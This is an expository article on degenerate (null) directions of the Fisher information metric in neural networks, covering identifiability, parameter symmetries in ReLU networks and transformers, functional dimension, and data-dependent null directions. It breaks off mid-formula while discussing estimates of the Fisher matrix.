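# Null directions of the Fisher information metric in neural networks, and how they are removed

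## What is the Fisher metric, and when is it degenerate?

The Fisher information metric measures distance between the settings of a statistical model. Two settings are close when the model makes nearly the same predictions at both, and far apart when a modest amount of data is enough to distinguish them. Harold Hotelling (around 1930) and C. R. Rao (in 1945) proposed the metric independently. Shun-ichi Amari and others later used it to develop information geometry, a field that treats a family of probability distributions as a curved space.

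A neural network's settings are its weights, and many different choices of weights compute the same function. Moving between two such choices changes the weights but not the predictions, so the Fisher metric can assign the move zero length. An ordinary metric assigns zero length only when the weights don't change. Much of what people want from a metric (distances, volumes, curvature, the natural gradient used in training) depends on that property, and researchers have proposed several ways to restore it. All of them start from the matrix that represents the metric.

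### From predictions to a matrix

A model p(y|x,θ) gives the probability of an output y for an input x, where θ is the vector of parameters. In a neural network model, the network turns x into a vector z = f(x,θ), and a fixed rule turns z into a distribution over y. In regression, z is usually the mean of a Gaussian. In classification, z holds the logits, which are raw scores that softmax converts into class probabilities.

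The Fisher matrix is

F(θ) = E[ ∇log p(y|x,θ) ∇log p(y|x,θ)ᵀ ],

where the gradients are with respect to θ and the average runs over inputs x and over outputs y that the model itself would produce at θ. (Putting the training labels in place of those y gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", which Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, considers a much poorer tool for optimisation.) For any direction v, the number vᵀFv is the average of (∇log p · v)², so it is never negative.

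The link to distance runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from another:

KL(θ, θ′) = E[ log p(y|x,θ) − log p(y|x,θ′) ],

with y coming from the model at θ. Set θ′ = θ + dθ and expand. The constant terms cancel. The first-order term is −E[∇log p]·dθ, and it vanishes, because probabilities sum to one at every θ and so their derivatives sum to zero. Differentiating the same sum twice shows that −E[∇²log p] equals F, which settles the second-order term:

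KL(θ, θ+dθ) ≈ ½ dθᵀ F(θ) dθ,

with an error of third order in dθ. The KL divergence is not symmetric, but as Martens points out, swapping its two arguments leaves the second-order term unchanged. Close to θ it therefore behaves like half a squared distance, and dθᵀF dθ is the squared length of the step dθ.

The chain rule brings out the part that the network plays. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs z with respect to the parameters, at a given x. Then ∇log p = Jᵀ∇_z log p, and since J does not depend on y it comes out of the average over y:

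F = E[ JᵀHJ ], with H = E[ ∇_z log p ∇_z log pᵀ ].

Here H is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to z, and the remaining average is over inputs. This construction uses J to turn a metric on the space of outputs into a metric on the weights. Geometers call this a pullback, and *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) presents it in that form.

Therefore, vᵀFv = E[ (Jv)ᵀH(Jv) ]. If Jv = 0 at every input, then vᵀFv = 0, and because F has no negative eigenvalues, Fv = 0. So every parameter direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order is a null direction.

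Whether the converse holds depends on H. With Gaussian outputs of unit variance, H is the identity, so the null directions are exactly those with Jv = 0. For a softmax classifier, H = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of class probabilities. Sun (2025) notes in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* that the vector of all ones is a null direction of this matrix. A null direction in parameter space only has to keep the output distribution fixed, and adding the same constant to every logit does that. So a classifier with a bias on each logit has a null direction with Jv ≠ 0, which raises all those biases equally.

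Whether a direction is null also depends on the inputs. Take f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a dataset in which x₂ is always zero. The direction that changes only w₂ is null on that dataset, although it changes the function elsewhere. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, call this an observed singularity, as opposed to an intrinsic one, which comes from the network's structure. They also show that with N inputs and m outputs, the rank of F is at most mN. A regression network with a million weights and ten outputs therefore has at least half a million null directions on a dataset of 50,000 examples, whatever its architecture. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) deliberately restricts the inputs to a fixed probe set, on which the products JᵀJ sum to the model's Fisher matrix. From the null directions of this matrix we can learn about equivalence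 on the probe set, but not necessarily on other inputs.

### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example is f(x) = awx, a linear network with one hidden unit, input weight w and output weight a. Let the output y be awx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let E[x²] = 1. With the parameters in the order (a, w), the Jacobian is J = (wx, ax) and H = 1, so F has rows (w², aw) and (aw, a²).

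This is the outer product of the vector (w, a) with itself. It has rank one except at a = w = 0. Its nonzero eigenvalue is a² + w², in the direction (w, a), and its null direction is (a, −w), since w·a − a·w = 0. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, build their minimal model from two copies of this one. In their picture, the settings with a given nonzero product aw form a hyperbola in the plane of the two weights. The null direction is tangent to the hyperbola, and (w, a) is perpendicular to it.

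The fact that (a, −w) is a null direction of F means only that it is tangent to the hyperbola on which aw is constant. Moving in a straight line from (a, w) to (a + ta, w − tw) changes the product to aw(1 − t²), and so changes the function. The KL divergence from the starting point is ½a²w²t⁴, which has no second-order term, and F captures only the second-order term. Keeping the function exactly fixed requires moving along the hyperbola, by multiplying a by some g and dividing w by g. Because this curve exists, the direction (a, −w) is flat as well as null.

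The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, so no data could distinguish them. Yet the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). A step of length 0.01 in the most sensitive direction produces a KL divergence of about 0.0001 at the first setting and 0.005 at the second, fifty times as much. Even the nonzero part of F therefore depends on how the slope is split between the two weights, which is arbitrary. If we describe the model by its slope aw alone, it has a single parameter and its Fisher matrix is the number 1 everywhere, so the metric on functions is well behaved. Ersoy and colleagues, following Amari, state the general rule that the Fisher matrix is a proper metric on coordinates that identify the distribution locally, and is generally singular when pulled back to redundant parameters.

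The training loss need not be flat along a null direction. Suppose the target slope is η and the loss includes a weight penalty (β/2)(a² + w²), with β smaller than η. Ersoy and colleagues find that, at the minimum, the loss has curvature 2β along (a, −w), while the Fisher matrix still gives zero in that direction. The penalty makes the loss lower for some weights than for others, but it doesn't make those weights any easier to distinguish using data.

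### Non-identifiable does not mean degenerate

A parameter setting is identifiable if no other setting gives the same distribution, and locally identifiable if no other nearby setting does. Non-identifiability and a singular Fisher matrix do not imply each other, although the a·w example has both.

Take a network with two hidden units, f(x) = v₁s(u₁x) + v₂s(u₂x), where s is the S-shaped sigmoid function. Exchanging (u₁, v₁) with (u₂, v₂) reorders the sum and changes nothing else, so whenever the two units differ, the setting has a twin and the model is non-identifiable. The twin sits some way off, however, and a jump to it gives no direction in which to take a small step. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found exactly when the Fisher matrix of a network with one sigmoid hidden layer is singular, assuming that the input density is continuous and positive everywhere.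 At least one of these must hold:

- some hidden unit has incoming weights that are all zero, so that it outputs a constant;
- some hidden unit has outgoing weights that are all zero;
- two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a common change of sign.

In each case, one can remove a unit and keep the same function by adjusting the remaining weights. At every other setting F is invertible, even though swapping two units always produces an equivalent network. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) gives a smaller example, a single unit v·tanh(w·x). The settings (w, v) and (−w, −v) give the same function, but F is degenerate only where v = 0 or w = 0.

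The converse is false, since a direction can be null without being flat. In the model f(x) = w³x, different values of w give different slopes, so the model is identifiable everywhere. But the derivative of f with respect to w is 3w²x, so F = 9w⁴, which is zero at w = 0. Data can still distinguish w = 0 from nearby values, but doing so takes many samples because the KL divergence between 0 and w is ½w⁶, which shrinks much faster than w² as w approaches 0.

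One model can show both failures. *Identification in Parametric Models* (*Econometrics*, 2022) considers a Gaussian with mean θ² and variance 1, which would arise if someone recorded the difference between a treated and an untreated subject but lost track of which was which. Its Fisher matrix is 4θ². At θ = 1 the matrix is 4, which is invertible, but θ = −1 gives the same distribution, so θ = 1 is not identifiable. At θ = 0 the matrix is zero, and therefore singular, even though θ = 0 is the only identifiable value, since no other value gives the same distribution.

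### Rothenberg's theorem

The econometrician Thomas Rothenberg (1971) proved in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter setting is locally identifiable if and only if its Fisher matrix F is nonsingular. The most important condition for networks is that the setting is a regular point, meaning that F has the same rank throughout some neighbourhood of it.

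One half of the equivalence needs no rank condition. If F is invertible at θ, then ½dθᵀF dθ is positive for every nonzero step and outweighs the third-order error when the step is small, so the KL divergence is positive and no nearby setting gives the same distribution. The other half uses constant rank. Suppose F is singular and has the same rank everywhere near θ. Then we can choose a null vector v at each nearby point so that v varies continuously, and follow these vectors to trace out a curve. At every point of the curve the average of (∇log p · v)² is zero, so log p does not change along the curve, and all its points are equivalent settings.

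For a·w·x, the rank is one everywhere except at the origin, so away from the origin the theorem applies and no setting is locally identifiable. The network with two distinct sigmoid units has an invertible F and is locally identifiable, since its twin lies outside the neighbourhood. For w³x, the rank is zero at w = 0 and one on either side, so there are no null vectors nearby to follow and the theorem does not apply at w = 0. A point where the rank changes may or may not be identifiable. F vanishes at both w = 0 in the cubic model and a = w = 0 in the product model, but only the first is identifiable. The *Econometrics* note *Identification in Parametric Models* explains that at such points an invertible F is sufficient for local identifiability but not necessary. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics due largely to Sumio Watanabe, deals with these points by other means.

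The remaining conditions are milder. The possible values of y must not depend on θ, the density must be smooth in θ, and the entries of F must be finite and continuous. Gaussian and softmax outputs satisfy the first condition. Smoothness can fail in networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t), because these networks have kinks, and there the theorem does not apply as it stands.

### Why information geometry meets the problem in networks

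Information geometry normally starts from a regular model, which Sun and Nielsen define as one whose parameters form an open, connected set on which F exists and is nonsingular. The main tools of information geometry use the inverse, F⁻¹. The natural gradient is F⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient. The Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precisely an unbiased estimator can recover θ from n examples, is F⁻¹/n. Amari and colleagues stress that this bound fails where F is degenerate. In the a·w model, it fails because no amount of data can determine a and w separately.

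The assumption is reasonable for the models that statisticians traditionally fit. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) compares logistic regression, s(b + wx), with the one-unit network c + v·s(b + wx). The logistic model has an invertible Fisher matrix as long as x varies. The network has two more parameters, c and v, and its Fisher matrix F is singular when w = 0 or v = 0. At w = 0 the hidden unit outputs a constant, so changing v has the same effect as changing c. At v = 0, changing b or w has no effect.

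The parameters of a regular model are coordinates, with one setting for each nearby distribution. A neural network's weights are not coordinates in this sense. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) explains that when a model has more parameters than it needs, several directions in parameter space correspond to a single direction on the model. The difference between two different parameter steps that have the same effect is a null direction.

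*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) distinguishes flat directions, where the eigenvalue of F is exactly zero, from the "sloppy" directions of many scientific models, where the eigenvalue is small and data constrain the parameters only weakly. If F has sloppy directions but no flat ones, it still has an inverse, though an ill-conditioned one. Collecting more data of the same kind helps constrain the parameters along a sloppy direction but never along a flat one.

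Redundancy is not purely a defect. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove, under minimal assumptions, that the best network of a given architecture beats a constant prediction whenever the inputs explain some of the variance of the outputs. In contrast, they show that for smooth, identifiable models, under some further conditions, one can always construct a relationship that the model misses completely, so that its best fit is a constant. They take this to suggest that the lack of identifiability is part of what sets neural networks apart from classical models.

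## Which parameter changes leave the outputs unchanged, and how many are there?

Some null directions come from a network's architecture and exist at every setting of its weights, while others appear only at particular settings or on particular data. The architectural ones come from parameter symmetries, which are transformations of the parameters that leave the network's output unchanged for every input.

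A symmetry produces null directions when it belongs to a continuous family. Suppose g(t) transforms the parameters, g(0) does nothing, and g(t)θ computes the same function for every t. As t varies, g(t)θ traces a curve through θ, and the curve's velocity at t = 0 is a null direction. It is also a flat direction, since the outputs stay fixed along the whole curve. These null directions are the tangent vectors at θ to its orbit, which is the set of all parameter settings to which the symmetries can map θ. To find them, we expand g(t)θ to first order in t.

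### Rescaling, shifts and normalisation

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, s), and multiplying s by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. We can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights w and bias b by c, divide its outgoing weights v by c, and keep the same function. With c = 1 + t, the first-order change is

(w, b, −v).

This is the null direction of the a·w model with a bias added. Each hidden unit has its own factor c, so a ReLU network has at least one null direction per hidden unit. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) extends this to any activation that satisfies σ(cs) = c^α σ(s), where dividing the outgoing weights by c^α cancels the effect of multiplying the unit's input by c. Smooth activations such as tanh and GELU do not scale this way, so units that use them have no rescaling direction.

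Many more parameter changes leave the outputs unchanged when there is no activation between two layers. If the network computes W₂W₁x with h units in the middle, any invertible h×h matrix G gives an equivalent network with weights GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹. Setting G = I + tA for small t gives G⁻¹ ≈ I − tA, so the tangent vector is (AW₁, −W₂A). The matrix A has h² free entries. If W₁ has rank h, then AW₁ is zero only when A is zero, so all h² directions are independent.

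Softmax creates h + 1 null directions in the last layer of a classifier if each class has a bias and its own weight vector on h hidden units. One direction raises all the biases equally. The other h come from adding the same vector u, which has h components, to the weights of every class. This raises every logit by u·x, where x now stands for the hidden units' outputs, and such a common shift leaves the softmax outputs unchanged.

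Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights w by c > 0 multiplies both the input and its standard deviation by c, so the factor cancels. The tangent vector is w itself, and no other parameters need to change. A bias added just before the normalisation also has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it. Layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation across the units for one example, so it cancels only a factor common to all the units, which gives one direction for the whole weight matrix. Most implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the scale of the weights slightly affects the output and the corresponding eigenvalue of F is tiny but not exactly zero.

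### Attention heads

An attention head in a transformer multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices to get a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V, each with d entries. The score between two tokens x and x′ is the dot product of the query of x and the key of x′, xW_QW_Kᵀx′ᵀ, up to a constant factor. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head takes the weighted average of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O.

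The four matrices of an attention head affect the output only through the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. Replacing W_Q by W_QG⁻¹ and W_K by W_KGᵀ leaves the first product unchanged for any invertible d×d matrix G. The corresponding tangent vectors are (−W_QA, W_KAᵀ), where A is any d×d matrix. Similarly, replacing W_V by W_VH⁻¹ and W_O by HW_O leaves the second product unchanged for any invertible d×d matrix H, with tangent vectors (−W_VB, BW_O) for any d×d matrix B. Each head therefore has d² query–key directions and d² value–output directions. Treating each orbit of these transformations as a single point leaves only the two products.

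Are there any others? Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for standard multi-head attention there are not. With h heads, query–key size d_k and value size d_v, the symmetry group is exactly

((GL(d_k))^h × (GL(d_v))^h) ⋊ S_h,

where GL(d) is the group of invertible d×d matrices and S_h permutes the heads. ("Gauge symmetry" is the physicists' name for a redundancy in a description.) The theorem has two conditions. The projection matrices must have full column rank, and the attention layer must satisfy a condition that they call head-wise attention controllability. It is easy to see why the theorem needs a rank condition. If some head had W_Q = 0, all its scores would be zero whatever W_K was, and every entry of W_K would be a null direction. Wang and Wang also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5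 billion parameters. Transformations in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and the transformations outside it that they tried produced large errors. Such a test can only rule out the transformations that someone thinks of trying, so the claim that the list is complete rests on the proof.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), used in models such as LLaMA and Qwen, remove most of the query–key null directions. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score therefore contains W_QRW_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens, and G cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. RoPE divides the d entries of each query and key into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, so G must act on each pair separately. A 2×2 matrix that commutes with rotations is a rotation times a scale factor, so G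 has two free numbers per pair. The companion paper *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that this reduces the query–key directions per head from d² to d, or from 4,096 to 64 when d = 64. The value–output directions all remain, because RoPE does not rotate the values.

| Component | Change that keeps the outputs | Tangent vector | Null directions |
|---|---|---|---|
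| ReLU unit | multiply w and b by c, divide v by c | (w, b, −v) | 1 per hidden unit |
| Two linear layers with h units between | W₁ → GW₁, W₂ → W₂G⁻¹ | (AW₁, −W₂A) | h² |
| Softmax on h hidden units | add the same vector and number to every class | equal rows, equal biases | h + 1 |
| Batch normalisation | multiply w by c | w | 1 per unit |
| Queries and keys | W_Q → W_QG⁻¹, W_K → W_KGᵀ | (−W_QA, W_KAᵀ) | d² per head (d with RoPE) |
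| Values and outputs | W_V → W_VG⁻¹, W_O → GW_O | (−W_VB, BW_O) | d² per head |

The attention counts apply only when every head has its own key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so they must also share one G for the keys and one for the values, which leaves fewer null directions.

A transformer can also have symmetries that involve many layers at once. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, considers rotations of the embedding space, the space of token vectors that all layers read from and write to. Rotating everything the layers write, and undoing the rotation wherever they read, can leave the function unchanged. Whether it does so exactly depends on the normalisation. Dividing a vector by its length commutes with every rotation, but subtracting the mean of its entries commutes only with rotations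 that preserve the all-ones direction. Wang and Wang write the symmetry group of a complete model as a product of one group per layer, which would not include a rotation shared by all layers. Their count is therefore safest to use for attention layers, with any shared rotations added to it.

A large network usually inherits the symmetries of its parts. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) proves that a symmetry of a subnetwork extends to the whole network if the rest of the network depends on the transformed parameters only through the subnetwork's output. If a transformation rescales a unit's incoming weights but compensates in only some of its outgoing weights, the change passes through the unit's other connections and alters the network's function.

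### Permutations add copies, not directions

Swapping two hidden units within a layer gives the same outputs at a parameter setting some distance away, and the number of these equivalent settings grows quickly with width. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 10¹⁵⁸. Flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged, so a layer of h tanh units has 2^h·h! equivalent arrangements. Attention heads within a layer can also be swapped without changing the outputs.

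None of these copies adds a null direction. If P is the matrix that reorders the parameters, the Fisher matrix at the new setting is PF(θ)Pᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as F(θ). Rescaling keeps the rank of F but changes its nonzero eigenvalues, as in the a·w model at the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that rescaling keeps the rank of the Jacobian on any set of inputs where the Jacobian exists.

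### Dead units, duplicate units and hidden symmetries

The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that compute it. The fibre contains the orbit, and for some networks the two are equal. The Zhao, Walters and Yu survey lists several such cases. Under known conditions, for example, permutations and sign flips connect any two settings of a tanh network that compute the same function.

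Those conditions exclude the kind of weight setting at which Fukumizu found the Fisher matrix of a sigmoid network to be singular, such as one with two duplicate units. Suppose two tanh units have the same incoming weight u, so together they contribute (v₁ + v₂)tanh(ux). Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so this direction is flat. A second null direction moves the two incoming weights apart. Changing u₁ by v₂t and u₂ by −v₁t changes the output, to first order, in proportion to v₁v₂t − v₂v₁t, which is zero. The second-order terms generally do not cancel, so this direction is null but not flat. Weight settings with exact duplicates are singular points, where the rank of F is lower than at nearby points, and randomly chosen weights almost never contain duplicates.

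In ReLU networks, by contrast, extra null directions can fill whole regions of parameter space. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a simple example, a unit in the second hidden layer or later whose incoming weights and bias are all negative. The unit outputs zero for every input to the network, because its own inputs come from other ReLU units and are never negative. Its output stays zero under small changes to its weights and bias. All of its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights are therefore null directions, and the rescaling symmetry accounts for only one of them.

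Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetries" for redundancies beyond permutation and rescaling. They describe four ways these can arise. One is a dead unit. A second, milder case occurs when two units in consecutive layers are never active for the same input. The weight between them then has no effect, because when the earlier unit is off, it sends zero, and when it is on, the later unit outputs zero. In a third case, a later ReLU cuts off part of what the earlier layers compute, which erases the effect of any parameters that mattered only in that part.

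The fourth mechanism occurs when the values that reach a layer all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. For example, if the outputs of one layer always satisfy x₁ = x₂, shifting weight from x₁ to x₂ in a unit of the next layer doesn't change that unit's weighted sum. Geometrically, the unit's boundary between on and off can rotate around its intersection with the subspace.

These redundancies exist only in some regions of parameter space, so the number of null directions of a ReLU network depends on its weights. Despite the name, they are not parameter symmetries in the sense used so far, because no single transformation leaves the outputs unchanged at every parameter setting.

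### Functional dimension

The functional dimension is the number of independent parameter directions that change the outputs to first order. For any N inputs, the Jacobians of the outputs with respect to the parameters can be stacked into one matrix. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, call the rank of this matrix the batch functional dimension. The functional dimension at θ is the largest such rank over all finite sets of inputs. The number of parameters minus the functional dimension is the number of null directions that no choice of inputs can remove.

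Their introductory example has one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output, which also passes through a ReLU:

f(x) = σ(eσ(ax + b) + fσ(cx + d) + g), with σ(s) = max(0, s).

The ReLU network max(0, e·max(0, ax + b) + f·max(0, cx + d) + g) has seven parameters. When d is negative and the other six are positive, the output is constant up to x = −b/a, then has slope ea, and from x = −d/c has slope ea + fc. Two bend points, two slopes and a height determine this function, so the functional dimension is 5, and the two null directions are the rescalings of the two hidden units. When c and f are positive and the other five parameters are negative, the output is zero up to a single bend point and then has slope fc. The bend point and the slope determine this function, so the functional dimension is 2 and there are five null directions. Two of them are the rescalings. Two more come from the first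 hidden unit, which no longer affects the output, and the fifth comes from a trade-off between d and g, which affect the output only through fd + g.

Theorems about an architecture usually concern the largest functional dimension over all its parameter settings. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron contributes a rescaling direction, so this maximum cannot exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that the maximum equals this bound whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Earlier results covered networks whose layers never widen, and networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

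A network with one hidden layer shows why one null direction per neuron should remain. Its function is a sum of terms v·max(0, w·x + b), and each term creates a crease where w·x + b = 0. The position of the crease determines w and b up to a common factor, and the change in slope across it determines the product of v and the length of w. Together they determine everything except how the scale is split between w and v. In deeper networks, the creases of later units bend where they meet the creases of earlier ones, and these bends carry information about how the layers connect. Grillo and Montúfar extend this kind of reconstruction to nearly all architectures, and show that each of these architectures has an open set of parameter settings that the function determines up to permutation and rescaling.

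The width condition excludes networks with single-unit layers, which can fall short of the bound. A network with one input and one unit in each of L hidden layers computes at most a ramp between two constant levels, so four numbers describe its function. The bound is L + 2, which exceeds four with three or more hidden layers.

The proof also shows that not all remaining redundancy comes from networks being larger than they need to be. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of settings at which no smaller version of the network can compute the same function, yet a continuous family of settings, not related by the known symmetries, computes that function. Pruning every removable neuron can therefore leave some hidden symmetries in place.

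An open set can be very small, so we can't infer from the theorem how often networks reach the maximum rank. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated this frequency by sampling. They used networks with one output and with the input and all hidden layers of equal width, and drew 5,000 random initialisations of each architecture. They computed the rank of the Jacobian on Gaussian inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the maximum possible rank. At depth 4 (three hidden layers), 25% of networks of width 5 reached the maximum, as did 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. At depth 6, the shares at the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%.

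Grigsby and colleagues' method can only underestimate the functional dimension, since a finite sample may miss the inputs at which some parameter matters. The networks measured at the maximum therefore certainly reached it, and some of the others may have too, although the conclusions did not depend on the number of sample points. Greater width helped only when the input dimension grew along with it. With the input dimension fixed at 5, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share of networks that reached the maximum. Many of the shortfalls clustered at multiples of the network's width. A dead unit would lower the functional dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never active together would lower it by one, so neither explains the pattern. They suggest that a later ReLU may erase earlier structure, or that a layer's values may lie in a subspace, but leave the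 question open. All of these networks were narrow and untrained, so the percentages do not apply directly to large trained models.

### Directions that are null only on the data

The Fisher matrix averages over actual inputs, which may leave many parameters unused. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes empirical-null directions, which leave the outputs on all training inputs unchanged to first order, from population-null directions, which do so for almost every input from the distribution that produced the training data. True redundancies are a narrower class of directions that have no first-order effect on the output at any possible input. The tangent vectors of symmetries are true redundancies for the network's predictions, and so are the hidden symmetries of ReLU networks.

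The model f = awx₁ + px₂ + qx₃ illustrates the difference. Suppose x₂ is nonzero for one input in ten thousand but zero throughout the training set, while x₃ is zero for every input in the population. Changing p has no effect on the training outputs but alters some future predictions, so the p direction is empirical-null but not population-null. The q direction is population-null, but changing q would affect the outputs if the population changed to include inputs with nonzero x₃. The direction (a, −w) in the first two weights is a true redundancy.

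If the training inputs are independent draws from the population, every population-null direction at a fixed θ is also empirical-null, with probability one. Kim does not extend this claim to a whole training run, where θ depends on the data. The converse usually fails, and Kim uses this gap to explain some cases of grokking, in which a network's test performance improves long after its training loss has converged. Along a direction that is empirical-null but not population-null, the training loss has no slope, so only weight decay moves the weights. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and momentum β, the component along such a direction shrinks by a factor of e roughly every (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps. For η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and β = 0.9, that is 10,000 steps. The theory is exact for models linear in their parameters with squared loss, and is a local approximation for networks. In an experiment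 on modular addition, the measured delay was nearly proportional to the predicted quantity, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes.

For N inputs with m outputs each, F has rank at most mN, so a network with more than mN parameters must have empirical-null directions. The bound is tighter for classifiers. Adding the same constant to all m logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the Fisher matrix of those probabilities with respect to the logits has rank at most m − 1, and F has rank at most (m − 1)N.

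Many of these directions extend to whole families of parameter settings that give the same outputs on the batch. Zhao, Walters and colleagues construct one such family for a network Uσ(VX) with n inputs, H hidden units, m outputs and a batch X of k examples, where k < H. They pick k hidden units whose activations on the batch form an invertible k×k matrix. The incoming and outgoing weights of the other H − k units can then change by any amount, because solving a linear system gives new outgoing weights for the chosen k units that restore every output on the batch. This family has (H − k)(m + n) dimensions. The outputs for other inputs generally change.

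Both kinds of data-dependent direction appear in experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained classifiers with three equal hidden layers on 6,000 images and computed the rank of the Jacobian on those images, on 20,000 test images and on random Gaussian inputs. On the random inputs, the rank nearly always equaled the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. In networks with up to about 21,000 parameters, the rank on the training images was lower than that but almost the same as the rank on the test images. More digit images would therefore have raised the rank little, so the additional null directions were close to population-null. In larger networks, the rank was higher on the test images than on the training images, so some directions that were null on the training images affected the outputs for other digit images. The test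 set was also larger, which allows a higher rank.

Adding noise to the pixels raised the rank on the training images almost to the maximum, partly because some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always blank, and the weights from those pixels have no effect until noise makes them nonzero. Training reduced the rank. In a network with 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden neurons, even the rank on random inputs fell from its maximum of 25,630 to 24,769 after 3,000 passes through the data. On those inputs, training had therefore added 861 null directions that rescaling does not explain.

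### Two worked counts

A ReLU classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 classes has 79,510 parameters. The first layer has 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases, and the second has 100 × 10 weights and 10 biases. Rescaling gives 100 null directions, and softmax shifts give 101, one for each hidden unit and one for the output biases. These 201 directions are independent if every hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight, because each rescaling changes a unit's incoming weights and the shifts change only the last layer. The rank of F is therefore at most 79,309. The crease argument shows that the rank equals this bound for typical weights when the inputs are varied enough.

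On 1,000 images, however, the rank is at most 9 × 1,000 = 9,000. That leaves at least 70,510 null directions, only 201 of which come from symmetries. With 8,813 or more images, the bound of 9 per image exceeds 79,309, the highest rank the symmetries allow, so it no longer limits the rank. Even then, each pixel that is blank in every image adds 100 null directions, one for each of its outgoing weights.

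GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head has size 64. Each head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 mixing directions, so the 144 heads have 1,179,648 in total, about 1% of the model's 124 million parameters. The total agrees with Wang and Wang's figure of more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a base transformer with 110 million parameters. A model of the same shape with RoPE would have 144 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040 mixing directions. The feed-forward layers add no rescaling directions, because GPT-2 uses GELU.

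The full number for GPT-2 is somewhat higher because some changes to its biases also leave the outputs unchanged. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's attention scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias passes through the weighted average unchanged because the attention weights sum to one, so the layer's output bias can cancel any change to it. Together, the key and value biases add 128 directions per head, or 18,432 in all. The layer norms before the attention and feed-forward blocks add more, because the linear maps that follow can compensate for changes to their gains and biases.

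### Why the measured rank depends on the method

When we compute the rank of a trained network's Fisher matrix F numerically, the result depends on the inputs, the cut-off below which we treat an eigenvalue as zero, and how we estimate F.

Random inputs are a reasonable choice for computing functional dimension. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, each with its own pattern of active units. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues let p be the probability that a random input falls in the least likely region, and n* the smallest number of inputs that can reach the maximum rank. If n is at least 2n*/p, then n random inputs fail to reach the maximum rank with probability at most 4/(np). A wide network can have a huge number of regions, some extremely unlikely, and the guarantee then requires an impractical number of inputs. For the same reason, we can learn little from random inputs about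 which directions are null on real images.

Rounding errors turn exact zeros into small numbers, so any program that computes a rank needs a cut-off. By default, NumPy discards singular values smaller than the product of the largest one, the matrix's longer dimension and the machine precision. For a Jacobian with 79,510 columns and fewer rows, this cut-off is about 1% of the largest singular value in single precision and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of it in double precision. The same weights and images can therefore give very different ranks in the two precisions. Computing the rank from the Jacobian is also more reliable than computing it from F. With Gaussian outputs, the eigenvalues of F are proportional to the squares of the Jacobian's singular values, so a ratio of 10⁻⁵ between two singular values becomes 10⁻¹⁰ between eigenvalues, which is too small to distinguish from rounding error in single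 precision.

Large models rarely allow an exact computation of F, and Sun compares several estimates. The exact matrix for a classifier requires the gradient of log p for every class at every input. A Monte Carlo estimate draws labels from the model's own predictions and averages the outer products of the resulting gradients. It is unbiased, but its variance can be unbounded. Sun proposes a cheaper estimate based on the function

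h(θ) = 2 Σₓ Σᵧ ξₓᵧ √p(y|x,θ),

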